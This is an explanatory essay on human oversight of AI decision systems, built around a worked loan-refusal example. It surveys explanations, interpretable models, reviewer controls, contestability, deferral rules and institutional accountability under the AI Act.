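A counterfactual explanation addresses that question directly. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who is refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They find such statements by searching for the altered inputs x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

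λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output the person wants. The first part is large when the model's output is far from y′, and the second is large when the altered data are far from the real data. The program raises λ, which sets how much the first part counts, until the output is close enough to y′. The search adjusts the data and holds the model's weights fixed, which is the reverse of training.

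The result depends heavily on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test scores. With raw distances, one student would have needed an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, to get an average prediction. When they instead divided each change by how much that input typically varies between people, the program left the grades unchanged for the same student and model and raised the test score from 18.3 to 34.9.

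The test also showed that counterfactuals can expose discrimination. For the two Black students in the sample, the smallest change included changing their race to white. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual describes only some of the factors a decision depends on.

The loan case is small enough to work through by hand:

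| Change to the applicant's data | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | Refuse |
| No missed payment | 50 | Approve |
| No new address | 45 | Refuse |
| One more year in the job | 45 | Refuse |
| One more year in the job and no new address | 55 | Approve |

Removing the missed payment is the only single change that leads to approval. This was not clear from the attributions. The address had an attribution of −8, two-thirds as much as the missed payment, although removing the address penalty alone would not help the applicant. The job had only −2, although another year there would add 10 points. The last row is useful to an applicant who did miss a payment, since waiting a year might be enough. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, not just the closest one.

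### Past cases and displayed uncertainty

Some systems explain an output by showing similar past cases. The lender's screen might list ten earlier borrowers with two years in the job, one missed payment and a new address, and show how many repaid. An officer can understand this without knowing anything about the model, and may notice that the current applicant differs from the ten in a way the data don't capture.

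Other systems display how uncertain they are, most simply with a confidence score. Sterz and colleagues describe a more careful method, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. A person chooses when the set has more than one answer; otherwise the decision is automatic. People who choose from such a set are more accurate on some tasks. A display of uncertainty helps a reviewer decide which cases deserve attention, though it is not strictly an explanation because it gives no reasons.

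### The false payment record

An explanation of the score, including the attribution and the counterfactual, can't show that the applicant really paid on time. Similar past cases would make matters worse, because the program would pick out people who really had missed a payment. A display of uncertainty would probably make the case look clear, since a score of 35 is well below the threshold of 50.

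The attribution and the counterfactual can show the officer where to look. The missed payment has the largest attribution and is the only entry that decides the case by itself, so it is the first one to compare with the bank statement. Wachter and colleagues had this use in mind when they wrote that counterfactuals let people make a "guided audit" of their data. The guidance covers only the data the system uses, so if the lender never asks about savings, they won't appear in any explanation of the score.

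### Should the model itself be readable?

People who agree that reviewers need reasons disagree about where the reasons should come from. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use readable models instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. By an "explanation", Rudin means a second model that imitates the first. LIME, one of the tools that Lundberg and Lee build on, produces such an imitation. It makes altered copies of a case, runs the opaque model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most.

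Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong". If the explanatory model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a reviewer cannot tell which.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that does not. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. Telling a defendant "you scored high because you are Black" could therefore be false, even if the simple model matched the COMPAS scores accurately.

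Rudin also complains that explanations leave out too much. Some tools for image models highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the result. In one example, a tool highlighted nearly the same areas of a picture for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The highlighting showed which areas affected the results, but not how the model used them.

These objections do not apply equally to every method. Shapley values, if calculated exactly, add up to the model's real output for the case being explained. Anyone with access to the model can confirm a counterfactual by running the altered data through it. The refused applicant's counterfactual score of 50 follows exactly from the lender's rule. Attributions and counterfactuals may be incomplete or easy to misread, as the examples above show, but they do not get the model's output wrong, as a poor imitation of the model can.

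Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful inputs, such as income or past convictions. Opaque models are usually defended as more accurate, and Lundberg and Lee take this for granted when they describe a tension between the two. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, and the most accurate models the team found were simple ones. The team gained far more from being able to read the results, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

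That evidence dates from 2018 and comes largely from Rudin's own fields, so it doesn't establish that a readable model will always be as accurate as an opaque one. But a lender should not assume that it will be less accurate. A lender can build a short model and compare its errors with those of the opaque one to see how much accuracy, if any, the opacity adds. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends roughly this as a default. It advises aiming for a readable model as accurate as the black box, and using the black box for high-stakes decisions only if absolutely necessary. For systems that process free text, such as a hiring tool built on a language model, there may be no short rule that works.

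A readable model also shows reviewers which factors it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. With a readable model, they could see the omission. A short model also gives clerks fewer entries to get wrong. If they mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% for a form with three.

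People who can read a model may still judge it badly. Wachter and colleagues cite a study in which researchers built models mainly from inputs that people considered fair. These models were less accurate and slightly more racially biased. Readable models also face a commercial obstacle, because a company that charges for each prediction can't easily sell three rules that a customer could copy onto a card. Rudin sees no way around this except through policy.

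### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Rudin is mainly concerned with whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation helps a person check the answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI system reports that there is a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the route, the person can follow the line and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. This check works no matter how the system found the route.

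When answers are this easy to check, even a poor system is useful. Fok and Weld imagine one that classifies images correctly only 10% of the time, working with a person who is right 80% of the time. If the person can always tell when the system is right, they accept those answers and do the rest themselves. Together they reach 82% accuracy (10% + 80% of the remaining 90%), which is better than either alone.

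Small changes to the task can remove this benefit. If the system's route crosses a wall, the person can tell that the route is bad, but not that the maze has no solution. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit proves little, because the person needs the shortest routes to all three. The same style of explanation can work for one task and fail for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is favourable, because the critic may later call the film terrible.

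Most explanations of predictions resemble the film review. Fok and Weld give two reasons why these explanations rarely expose errors. A system can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, which reassures the reviewer. It can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, in which case the reviewer may reject the answer and at best has to redo the work. Their survey of earlier experiments fits this account. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a later review of 22 studies, found that measures to improve people's reliance on AI had mixed effects.

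Fok and Weld count lending among the tasks where explanations do not allow verification. They are clearly right about the prediction itself, since nobody can check today whether an applicant will repay next year, and one of two applicants with identical data may default while the other repays. But the prediction rests on records, which an officer can check. If comparing one entry with its source takes five minutes, checking a file of 60 entries would take five hours, so nobody will do it. An explanation that identifies the entry that decided the case reduces the check to five minutes. The explanation makes the error faster to find, but only because the error is in the data. If the rule itself gave too much weight to missed payments, the same explanation would give the officer nothing to compare the rule with.

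The missed payment is also an example of a plausible reason. Lenders are right to care about missed payments, so an officer who reads "missed payment, −12" may accept it and move on.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller thinks the problem begins earlier, when the system gives its answer. He asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says what you should do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

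Most explainable AI, like Bluster, recommends one option and explains why that option is right. A counterfactual is only a partial exception, because it shows what would have led to another result but gives no reason to think that result would be good. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which need not recommend anything. It can narrow down the options, and it then sets out the evidence for and against whichever one the person wants to consider.

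His illustration is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine the other two diagnoses in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

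One way to quantify such evidence is the "weight of evidence", which compares how common a fact is when a hypothesis is true and when it is false. If 30% of borrowers who default had missed an earlier payment, against 10% of those who repay, a missed payment is three times as common among defaulters. The weight is the logarithm of that ratio, so the weights of unrelated facts can be added. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a design based on this measure in *Towards the New XAI*. People decided more accurately with it than with recommendations, though they ignored good evidence slightly more often.

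At the lender, the officer would open the file without seeing "refuse". An officer who was inclined to approve would see two years in the job in favour, and the missed payment and new address against. The false record would still count against the applicant. But an officer who had read the bank statement first and already leaned towards approval would have a reason to ask why the statement and the record disagreed, which is a plausible but unproven advantage.

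Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting or rejecting one. People tend to dislike tools that make them think harder. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) likewise considers the effort worthwhile mainly when the stakes are high and the decision maker has time. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. A lender that refuses thousands of people a week could hardly ask its officers to weigh the evidence in every file, but it could ask them to do so for applicants who appeal.

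## The view that reviewers need the power to change the system

Explanations and evidence give a loan officer more information about a refusal, but the officer can still only accept or override it. Some researchers think reviewers need control over the system as well as an understanding of it. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who can only observe a system can't stop a risk from becoming a harm.

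The case for giving reviewers more control is clearest when the rule is wrong. Suppose the lender's system penalizes applicants for having a new address, which turns out to have nothing to do with whether people repay. The penalty causes 20 unjustified refusals a week. If officers notice and override half of them, the lender will still wrongly refuse about 520 people a year, and the officers will have to find the same fault in each file they correct. Removing the penalty would prevent all 20 refusals a week, including those the officers would have missed.

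Giving users control can also help improve a system as they use it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a cycle in which users step in, see what happens, and learn about both the system and their own task. If they keep making the same correction, somebody should change the system.

### Temporary and permanent changes

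Herrmann calls a system intervenable if its interface lets people step in easily and in several ways, and step out again. An intervention in this sense applies to one case or for a limited time, and then the system returns to normal. A reconfiguration changes the system permanently. Herrmann's example is an office coffee machine with a knob that adds water to a single cup. If the knob also changed every later cup, it would surprise the next person.

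A truck's emergency braking assistant may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time and signals when it is active again. If drivers press this button at every motorway entrance, the manufacturer can also see what needs fixing.

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take. At the lowest level, people pause the system or reject an output. Higher up, they change a threshold to see what would happen, or set a rule for future cases. At the top, they have to consider side effects on several connected processes. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, but did not test the levels. He acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind.

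A lender might find it more useful to order the controls by reach, meaning how much of the system's later behaviour each one changes:

| Control | What someone at the lender does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts all scoring | Decisions wait, but the rule stays the same |
| Undo | Withdraws a refusal already sent | One past decision |
| Override | Approves the applicant despite the score of 35 | One decision, while the false record remains |
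| Correct an input | Deletes the false missed payment | This applicant's score, now and in future |
| Change a setting | Moves the threshold, slows the queue or displays payment histories | Later decisions near the threshold, or how officers work |
| Remove a factor | Drops the address penalty | The score of every later applicant with a new address |
| Retrain | Uses past corrections as training examples | Potentially every later score |

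Which control a reviewer needs depends on where the fault is. Correcting the payment record would get the refused applicant approved, but dropping the address penalty alone would not. Dropping it would help a different applicant, who has one year in the job, no missed payments and a new address, by raising their score from 40 to 50.

A control that changes the rule for every applicant can do damage when it is used to make up for one false record. If the officer could only move the threshold, approving the first applicant would mean lowering it to 35. The lender would then also approve someone with three years in the job and two real missed payments, who scores 40 + 30 − 30 = 40.

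*Human-controllable AI* (2025) therefore recommends interfaces with several layers of control, from fine to coarse, plus a simple emergency control. Herrmann adds that everyone affected must be able to tell when an intervention begins and ends, and that users must be able to undo its effects. Without a way to undo changes, an officer who wants to learn what a setting does has to test it on real applicants.

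### Adaptable and adaptive automation

In adaptable automation, a person decides when the system changes its behaviour. An officer might slow the queue after lunch or ask for the full payment history in a difficult case. In adaptive automation, the system makes these changes automatically, for example by slowing the queue when it detects that the officer has started approving files within seconds.

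*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats human control and automation as two separate dimensions and argues that good design can achieve high levels of both. The lender, for example, could score every application automatically and still let officers correct any record.

Experimental support for adaptable systems is limited. Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022), in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle Itself?*, put 24 drivers in a simulator with two steering settings, one more sensitive than the other. In one condition, the car switched between the settings automatically. In another, drivers switched by pressing a button, and a dashboard arrow advised them when. On curved roads, drivers kept their lane better and reported less effort when the car switched by itself, yet a substantial share ranked the automatic system low.

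That comparison favoured the machine because the researchers had chosen the switching points in advance, so the car could hardly get them wrong. Melman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found the machine's triggers confusing or inappropriate, reported a higher workload and preferred to make the changes themselves.

People who can adjust a system may also fail to do so when it matters. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) asked people to pick the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of a series of missions, with advice from a system that was sometimes wrong. When participants could choose how much of the system's reasoning to see, they asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions. They asked for it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. Their decisions were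 no more accurate than with a fixed display.

Adjustable automation helped pilots supervise several uncrewed aircraft. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes a study by Calhoun and colleagues in which pilots could switch among four modes, from manual control to high-level commands. The results were promising, and the pilots wanted even more flexibility, such as using several modes within one task.

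A mixture of the two approaches may work best. According to *Teaming with Technology*, a review of studies on adaptive automation, such systems reliably reduce workload and moderately improve performance. People's trust in them is healthier when they can see each change and quickly override it. The lender's software could slow the queue automatically, notify the officer, and let the officer speed it up again.

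### Contestable by design

The applicant has the most reason to look for the false payment record, despite not being a reviewer. Contestability gives the applicant some control too. People often think of it as an appeal after the decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) found this view in most of the submissions it analysed from an Australian consultation on AI ethics.

*Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) argues that this is too late, and that contestability should be a requirement at every stage of a system's life. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that Almada wants, at a minimum, systems that let users and third parties effectively obtain human intervention in a decision.

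Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed the literature and collected five features that such a system could have. At the lender, they might look like this:

- *Built-in safeguards.* A second system outside the lender's control checks each decision, and a person reviews any disagreement. If that system used bank statements instead of the lender's own payment records, it would disagree about the refused applicant.
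- *Interactive control.* An officer can override the score or, where that isn't possible, add information for the system to take into account.
- *Explanations.* The lender tells the applicant how it reached the decision and why it considers the decision justified.
- *Requests for human review.* The applicant can put an argument to someone who has the authority to change the outcome, and that person has to answer it.
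- *Tools for outside scrutiny.* Outsiders can examine documents about how the whole system works and performs.

Alfrink and colleagues also list practices for developers, such as involving the people a system will affect before it goes into use. Applicants' representatives could then argue about whether a new address should count against anyone. An appeal against a single refusal rarely raises that question, because it deals with one person's case. For the same reason, Alfrink and colleagues suggest publicising appeals, so that people can compare their treatment and find others with the same complaint.

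These are proposals drawn from other papers. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), which builds on the framework, says the framework has not been validated and lacks guidance for practitioners. Contestability could also shift the work of finding errors onto the people who suffer from them. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal. Some didn't know how, and others expected no response.

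### Replacing a wrong concept

A correction is easy to make in the lender's rule because every input has a name. A neural network that reads scanned documents or images has no such inputs, only millions of numbers that mean nothing to an officer. Concept bottleneck models solve this by splitting the task in two. The first part, g, turns the raw input x into a short list of named concepts, c. The second part, f, uses only that list to produce the answer, y:

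c = g(x), then y = f(c)

A person who sees a wrong concept can replace it. The second part then runs again on the corrected list, c′, and gives a new answer, f(c′).

Suppose the lender uses such a model to read scanned bank statements, with its old scoring rule as the second part. The model misreads a payment as missed, and the officer corrects it:

| | Years in job | Missed payments | New address | Score |
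|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reading | 2 | 1 | Yes | 35 |
| After the correction | 2 | 0 | Yes | 50 |

The officer doesn't need to know how the first part works or why it went wrong. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that correcting concepts this way could substantially improve accuracy. They also explained that the second part must receive only the concepts, because if it also received the scanned page, the misread payment might still lower the score after the officer had corrected it.

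Reviewers have time for only a few corrections, so it matters which concepts they check. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that correcting concepts in a well-chosen order could cut the error more than tenfold compared with the existing method, for the same number of corrections. The method in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) starts with the concepts most likely to change the answer. In the loan case, that would be the missed payment.

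Even well-informed corrections can make right answers wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test in which a program adjusted concepts to match each image's known labels. On bird photographs, accuracy rose from 76% to 83%. The adjustments fixed 61% of the wrong answers but changed 10% of the right ones. Out of every 100 photographs, about 14 answers were fixed and nearly 8 became wrong.

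People benefit less than these automated tests suggest. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, gave 705 people one of two tasks, telling fraudulent emails from legitimate ones or telling two species of sparrow apart. The model was right in 80% of the cases they saw. The participants' own accuracy depended on the help they got:

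| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Being able to change concepts added almost nothing to seeing them. About a third of the people who could make changes never did. Those who did reached 86% accuracy on the birds, significantly better than with the model's answer alone, but there was no such gain on the emails. Bogani and colleagues suggest that corrections help when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to see. A striped chest is visible in a photograph, but people can disagree about whether an email conveys time pressure. The more active participants may also have been more motivated, though Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference.

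Experts had trouble too. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin conditions with a model whose concepts they could adjust. Seven made 93 adjustments, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. The concepts often became more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model gave weight to different concepts than the experts did. The same can happen with the lender's rule, where correcting a wrong address entry would not change the refusal.

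Nearly half of the 93 adjustments looked more like experiments than corrections, because the experts tried intermediate values or changed the same concept repeatedly. That fits Herrmann's idea that people use controls to learn how a system behaves.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Officers can use these controls only on files they open, so somebody has to decide which files they see. One method is to use conformal prediction, which produces the sets of possible answers mentioned earlier, and send a case to a person when its set has more than one answer.

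For this, the lender needs a model that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. It also needs past borrowers whose outcomes it knows and whose data it did not use to train the model. It then takes four steps:

1. For each past borrower, subtract the probability that the model gave to the real outcome from 1. If the model gave a 70% chance of repayment and the borrower repaid, the result is 0.30. A larger number means a worse prediction.
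2. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest.
3. For n borrowers and sets that should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, find the number in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 borrowers, this is the 90th. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new applicant, include every outcome for which the same calculation gives 0.65 or less. These are the outcomes that the model considers at least 35% likely.

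An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying gets a set with one answer, "repay". An applicant with a 55% chance gets both "repay" and "default", because the model estimates a 45% chance of default. The second applicant's file goes to an officer.

The 90% guarantee holds if the new applicant resembles the 99 past borrowers. The applicant's number is then equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, the set contains the right answer.

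The 90% is an average over all applicants, and the automatic decisions are right less often. A set with both answers always contains the right one, so all the errors fall on applicants whose sets have only one answer. If 40% of applicants get both answers and the sets miss the right answer for 10% of all applicants, then 10 of every 60 automatic decisions are wrong, or about 17%.

The guarantee also depends on new applicants resembling the past borrowers, but a lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. Like other displays of uncertainty, conformal prediction would probably not reveal the false payment record.

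### When a review is worth its cost

A system can be unsure about a case that a person would find just as hard. Deferral, in which the system passes some cases to a person instead of deciding them, should therefore depend on how well the person would do. The basic rule compares expected losses. The system should defer when

L × (reviewer's chance of error) + c < L × (model's chance of error)

where L is the loss from one error and c is the cost of one review. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, the figures might be:

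| Who decides | Chance of error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 20% | 20 |
| A reviewer who works independently | 12% | 12 + 5 = 17 |
| A reviewer whom the model's output has influenced | 16% | 16 + 5 = 21 |

A reviewer is worth the cost only if their error rate is lower than the model's by more than c ÷ L, which is 5 percentage points here. The independent reviewer's error rate is 8 points lower, so the system should defer to that reviewer, which reduces the expected cost from 20 to 17. It should not defer to the influenced reviewer, whose error rate is only 4 points lower than the model's. A lender might therefore hide the model's score until the officer has reached a decision.

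The figures have to describe the cases that the system would pass on, because an officer who is wrong about 12% of all files may be wrong more often about the difficult ones. The lender also has to decide whose losses count. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the lender 20 in lost interest and the applicant 80. If the lender counts only its own 20, the model's expected loss is 4 and the independent reviewer's is 2.4 + 5 = 7.4, so no officer will see the case. If it counts both losses, the total is 100 and the case goes to an officer.

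### Learning from corrections

Retraining has the widest reach of the seven controls. The system records each case, its own output, the officer's correction and preferably the reason for it. Developers add these records to the training data and retrain the model. Alfrink and colleagues describe proposals to use appeals and added information in the same way, and to build successful challenges into the rewards used to train a model.

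A model trained on reviewers' corrections may learn their habits along with their knowledge. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two districts. Officers know the first district well and correct 40 of those refusals, but they correct only 10 in the second. A model trained on the results will learn to approve more people in the first district. If the developers treat every uncorrected refusal as correct, they will also add 60 mislabeled examples from the first district and 90 from the second to the training data.

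Almada warns in general terms that human intervention can introduce its own biases. Alfrink and colleagues, who draw on Almada here, recommend comparing the results of human-controlled and fully automated decisions. Neither measures how far retraining spreads a reviewer's bias.

The lender could reduce the risk by training only on files that someone had actually checked. It could also have a second officer decide a random sample of cases, including refusals that nobody had challenged, without seeing the first officer's answer. As a further safeguard, Herrmann suggests requiring a human expert to approve what the model has learned before the change takes effect.

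### Too little time to use the controls

Extra controls don't help reviewers who have no time to use them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. The experts wanted to contribute meaningfully, but many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

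Supporters of adjustable systems can reply that this is a reason to give reviewers controls that affect more than one answer at a time. The 82 answers came from two exercises with 41 answers each. If the system kept misreading one part of an exercise, a reviewer who could correct the grading instructions might fix many grades at once. The reviewer would still need some time away from reviewing single answers to notice the pattern.

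### Local fixes that harm other cases

When a change affects many cases, a mistake also does more harm, as with the threshold that the officer lowered to 35. The usual remedy is to test the change on old cases first. Herrmann gives the example of a factory system that warns when a pump is about to fail. An operator who thinks it warns too often could raise the threshold, then check whether the system would still have warned of past failures.

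The lender could likewise rerun last year's applications without the address penalty and list every decision that changes. This would show how many more people it would have approved, but not how many of them would have repaid, because it never lent to them. To find out, the lender could drop the penalty for a limited period or for a small share of applicants, and restore it if too many defaulted.

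### Who may change a rule

An officer who sees one file at a time is poorly placed to decide how the lender should treat everyone. Other officers also need to know which rule is in force. Herrmann would let users make small adjustments themselves but leave larger ones to technical experts, with managers setting out who may do what. At the lender, officers might be allowed to correct records and override refusals themselves, but only to propose removing the address penalty.

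Deployers also have a legal reason to be cautious about changing a system. Urquhart and colleagues point out that under the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, anyone who made a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system would take on the provider's duties. The final Act kept this rule. A lender that rebuilt a scoring product it had bought could therefore become responsible for the product's design and documentation. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance do not count as substantial, so a provider can include settings that customers may change without taking on its duties.

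Permission alone may not be enough. Herrmann expects that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation protects them when they do.

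## The view that oversight is the work of institutions

Supporters of the institutional view think that the success of oversight depends mainly on relations between the reviewer and other people. An officer who overrides a refusal needs a manager who permits it, and an officer who thinks the address penalty is wrong needs someone with the power to remove it. In the lender's case, the supplier chose the inputs, managers set the threshold and the officers' targets, a clerk entered the payment record, and the applicant knows that the record is false. Each knows something the others would need to find the fault, but an officer looking at one file sees very little of this.

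Some causes of harm lie outside the software. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, better explanations on employees' screens would not have changed the targets that rewarded them for sending more notices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. For example, reviewers' training should include outputs that the trainers know to be wrong, and overriding the system shouldn't hurt a reviewer's career when their manager counts finished cases.

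### Looking across a system

Ananny and Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* that looking inside a system is not enough to understand or govern it. They treat an algorithmic system as code and data together with the people, institutions and habits involved in using them. Anyone who wants to hold the system accountable has to examine all of these parts and how they affect one another.

The lender's rule is a good test of this argument because it is short enough for anyone to read. A reader can see that a new address lowers the score by 10 points, but cannot tell from the rule who proposed the penalty, whether anyone tested it, or whether officers quietly ignore it. The reader also cannot tell that renters move more often than homeowners, so that the penalty falls mostly on them.

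Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of transparency. One is technical. Google's engineers had full access to their photo software when it labelled Black people as gorillas, yet could not say precisely where the fault lay. Another is that systems change over time, so even the complete code and training data give only a snapshot. An organisation can also bury the important facts by disclosing too much, like a company that answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper.

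These examples show that transparency can fail, but not how often. Ananny and Crawford accept that access to the code may be necessary, but they reject the inference that being able to see a system means being able to control it.

Johnson, in *Algorithmic accountability in the making*, argues that accountability has to fill that gap. The paper describes it as a social practice in which people answer to a forum, under shared norms, and face sanctions if they fall short. On this account, a manager would be accountable for the lender's rule if they had to defend the address penalty before a regulator with the power to fine the lender, but publishing the rule would not make anyone accountable for it.

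### Designing for distrust

Reviewers are fallible too, and Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, draws on democratic theory to plan for that. Citizens can reasonably trust a democratic government because elections, courts and the separation of powers are designed on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. Laux wants the institutions around AI to be designed on the same assumption about the people who oversee it.

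That covers both first-degree overseers, such as the loan officer who confirms refusals, and second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, who correct decisions afterwards. People in either group may lack the skill for the task or have the wrong incentives. Laux offers six principles against these failings, which might look like this at the lender:

- *Justification.* The lender has to show that its officers can do the job, ideally by testing them.
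- *Periodical mandates.* Auditors rotate, so that none of them has to please the lender to win the next contract.
- *Collective decisions.* Several people decide important cases together, in case one of them is biased or corrupt.
- *Limited powers.* No oversight body controls everything, and each one has another that can check it.
- *Accountability.* Applicants can complain, appeal or go to court.
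- *Transparency.* The lender discloses how its oversight works, how well its officers did in tests, and whether they themselves rely on AI.

Some of these principles conflict. An auditor who leaves after two years takes their experience with them, so Laux would combine rotation with a minimum level of competence. The AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match may guard against one person's bad motives, but Laux thinks pooling their knowledge would take at least a third member, and groups sometimes amplify their members' errors. Laux expects all the applicable principles to improve incentives but is much less sure that they improve competence. These predictions come from theory and were made mainly for public bodies, and Laux did not test them.

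### Evidence before use

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use a system. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that most assign people a task they cannot reliably perform. Green proposes a two-stage alternative for government agencies making high-stakes decisions.

In the first stage, the agency has to justify the system in writing. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the system is, and Green puts police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes:

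| | Little need for judgement | Great need for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides all or most of it | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also needs evidence that the combination works. Green suggests starting with quick, inexpensive online experiments on members of the public, which can expose problems, and then testing the professionals who will use the system. The agency may go ahead only if these tests suggest that decisions will improve and that people can perform the oversight it has planned. It must then keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

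In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council votes after a public report and an open meeting.

If an agency's leaders adopted a system without evidence that staff could oversee it, under Green's procedure they could no longer blame the staff for its failures, though staff could still bear some of the blame.

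Laux supports the demand for evidence but sees a limit to it. People can agree to count deaths and injuries, but they disagree about what makes a decision fair, so a written justification may give a false impression of certainty. A public lender could measure how many planted false records its officers find, but no such test would settle whether it is fair to penalise people for moving house. Green's second stage offers a partial answer, because an elected body can decide that question openly.

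### What each tool records

Governance tools supply the information that such institutions need. They differ in what they record and in who gets to read it:

| Tool | What it would record at the lender | Who can usually read it | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Each score, with its time, inputs and system version | The lender, its supplier and regulators | Reconstruct a decision |
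| Override record | Who changed a decision, how and why | The lender's managers and auditors | Look for patterns in the corrections |
| Model documentation | How the supplier built and tested the system | Regulators, and the lender in a shorter form | Check whether the system suits the lender's applicants |
| Public register | The system's existence, purpose and owner | Anyone | Find out whom to ask |
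| Impact assessment | Whom the system may harm, and the plans to prevent it | Regulators and sometimes the public | Object to the plans, or compare them with practice |
| Independent audit | How the system and its reviewers really perform | Whoever commissioned it, and sometimes the public | Test the lender's own account |
| Complaint channel | What applicants believe went wrong | The lender or authority that receives the complaint | Reopen a case and connect it with similar ones |

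Event logs have to be complete to be useful. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automated checks against the AI Act, requires logs to record a system identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. It also requires a link to the version of the system that was running, since nobody can reproduce a decision without knowing which version made it. The Act's minimum retention period of six months is short for a lender, because a pattern in refusals may take a year to appear and a borrower may take longer to default.

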